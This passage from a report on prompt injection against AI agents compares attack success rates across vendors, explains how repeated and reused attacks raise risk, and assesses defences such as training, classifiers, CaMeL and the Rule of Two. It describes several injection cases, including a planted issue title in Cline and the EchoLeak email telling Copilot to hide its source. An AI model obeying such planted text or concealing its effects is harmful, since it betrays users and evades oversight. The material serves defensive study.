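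Newer models are not always more robust. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects and adjusted them before release. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, but developers use similar training against both.

### Why these figures cannot be compared directly

OpenAI's 0.21% looks about ten times better than the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 on a test by Gray Swan. But OpenAI's figure is an average for single attacks that OpenAI generated itself, while Anthropic's is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. When both companies report Gray Swan results for 15 attempts, the order reverses:

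- Claude Opus 5: 2.0%
- Claude Mythos 5: 2.6%
- Claude Fable 5: 2.8%
- Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5%
- GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%.

Even this comparison is imperfect. OpenAI's results rest on 1,810 attacks from the arenas held in early 2026, and Gray Swan plans new rounds every quarter, so two system cards may use different sets of attacks. Gray Swan also gives each developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models, to help fix weaknesses. A better score may therefore partly reflect training on similar attacks.

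Safeguards outside the model also affect how often attacks succeed. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, and VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged. Buyers need the success rate for the product they will use, while researchers comparing models need the rate without safeguards.

VentureBeat compared what four companies disclosed in spring 2026. Anthropic used an outside benchmark, an automated attacker and its own browser test, and OpenAI used an internal test of connected services. Google split its safety information between two documents, and Meta had no system card for a closed model. OpenAI has since dropped the connected-services test because recent models passed nearly all of it, so its newer figures can't extend the older series.

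A single company's figures can also be hard to compare over time. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% on Anthropic's coding test in February, but the later Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09%. The rates alone don't show whether the newer model is less resistant or Anthropic made the attacks harder.

### How repetition raises a small rate

An attacker who can try many times needs only one success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

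1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table also shows a filter that stops 95% of attacks, a rate Willison calls a failing grade, and the 0.21% failure rate OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
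| 0.21% | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |

If each attempt independently has a small probability *p* of success, an attacker who makes 1/*p* attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a developer cuts *p* to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes an hour of work, but a minor one if a program sends the malicious emails.

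Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It greatly overstates the risk for Opus 4.6 in the computer-use test. At 17.8% per attempt, it gives a 79% chance of at least one success within eight attempts and almost 100% within 200, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

The likely reason is that 17.8% is an average over easy and hard scenarios. As an extreme example, suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of five and never in the other four. The average success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after a thousand, because repeating the attack doesn't help in the four scenarios where it never works.

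The average attack success rate greatly understates the risk for someone who uses the agent in a vulnerable situation. Opus 4.5 had the best result in the Gray Swan competition, yet the prompt injection Adnan Khan planted in an issue title worked on the same model every time in a copy of Cline's project.

The formula understates the risk when attackers learn from their failures, because later attempts have a better chance than earlier ones. Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the model they had first beaten. By comparison, the average success rate for a new attempt on Opus 4.5 was 0.5%. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker could send such a template to thousands of people who use the same product, and if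 it worked on one person's agent, it would tend to work on the others.

If a company blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages, an attacker may never get a hundred attempts. Repeated attempts at indirect injection are harder to detect and block because they can come from different addresses, web pages and bug reports.

### Training and classifiers

Training is the main reason for the falling rates. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the model's response and tries again. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections. It kept GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders can't use GPT-Red's capabilities. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injection.

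Indirect attacks remained harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. The gap would make sense if models are better at ranking a user below a developer than at recognising an instruction inside a document they have to read.

OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, which it uses in its own tests of Astra. Astra failed about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on those tests, but only about a third as often on Gray Swan's human-written attacks. The two tests measure different things, so the gap is hard to interpret exactly, though it suggests that part of the gain is specific to the kind of attack GPT-Red produces.

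Better general ability doesn't seem to replace this training. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link, possibly due to chance, between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Training against injection doesn't guarantee a good result either. Meta trained SecAlign 70B specifically to resist injection, but it was still among the less robust models in the competition.

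Classifiers add a check outside the model, for example by scanning web pages before the agent reads them. Safeguards of this kind cut an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in computer use from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Neither method guarantees that a particular attack will fail, because a model still processes the hostile text and determines the response to it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what the agent does.

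### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
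3. When a step needs information from an email or web page, a separate model extracts it. This model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of information came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against security rules.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the latest meeting notes. The planning model writes a plan to look up the address and send one file. Hostile text in the notes can't add a step that deletes the user's files, because the plan is written before the second model reads the notes. The text could still supply the attacker's address, so a rule has to stop the agent from sending the report to anyone who isn't allowed to see it.

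The interpreter enforces these guarantees however persuasive the text is, provided that the interpreter has no bugs and the rules are right. CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with its protections in force in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

That drawback would probably be greater for some of the agents in this report. CaMeL works best when the steps can be planned before the agent reads anything. A coding agent investigating a bug has to read an error message to know what to do next, and the attack through Sentry's error reports happened at this step. Someone also has to write the security rules, and if the user is often asked for approval under those rules, approval fatigue returns.

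CaMeL doesn't ensure that the extracted information is true. A hostile email can still make the agent give the user a false summary, which does harm without any forbidden tool call.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Microsoft recommends for build pipelines, is meant to limit the harm a successful prompt injection can do. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the following in one session: untrusted text, sensitive access, and the ability to act or communicate. If it needs all three, someone should supervise it, for example by approving its actions.

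A developer can apply the rule to existing products without building a new interpreter. For example, an agent that summarises strangers' emails could be unable to send anything, and a separate agent that can send messages could work only on text from the user.

The rule has no success rate because it doesn't change how a model reacts to hostile text. It is also coarser than CaMeL, which can allow an agent to send a file to one person and not another. An agent with only two of the three can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text and posts publicly could spread an attacker's message under a company's name, even without access to private data. The exception for human approval depends on the person's attention, which was poor in Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands.

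### Injection attempts in the wild

Laboratory success rates don't show how often people attempt these attacks, which security companies try to measure by looking for hostile text in the traffic they monitor. Check Point Research (2026) reports that its detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed in May. The company takes this as a sign that indirect injection is growing, because attacks hidden in documents and aimed at agents tend to be longer than those a user types.

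The length of a text is only indirect evidence of where it came from. A company testing its own defences may also send long attack texts, and an improved detector would find more of them even if attackers did nothing new. The 1% figure covers only prompts that Check Point monitors, which may not resemble other companies' traffic.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones when real attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were attacks, a detector that caught every attack but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless prompts would raise about 600 alarms, about 500 of them false. Check Point's detector may do much better, but a share below 1% is difficult to interpret without knowing the detector's error rate.

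Google searched public web pages for phrases common in known injection attacks, had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. The review should remove many harmless cases, such as articles that quote an injection to explain it. Google found a range of attempts to manipulate AI systems, but acknowledges that its method can miss unusual wording. Careful attackers would avoid common phrases, so the search is likely to find mostly the cruder attempts.

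Detecting an injection attempt shows that someone wrote or sent suspicious text. To confirm that the attack succeeded, investigators also need evidence that an agent read the text and made the tool call the attacker wanted. This usually requires the victim's logs, which the victim may have no reason to check because an attack can leave no visible sign. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction to Copilot not to cite it as a source, and thousands of the attacks in the Gray Swan competition left no sign in the agent's final answer.
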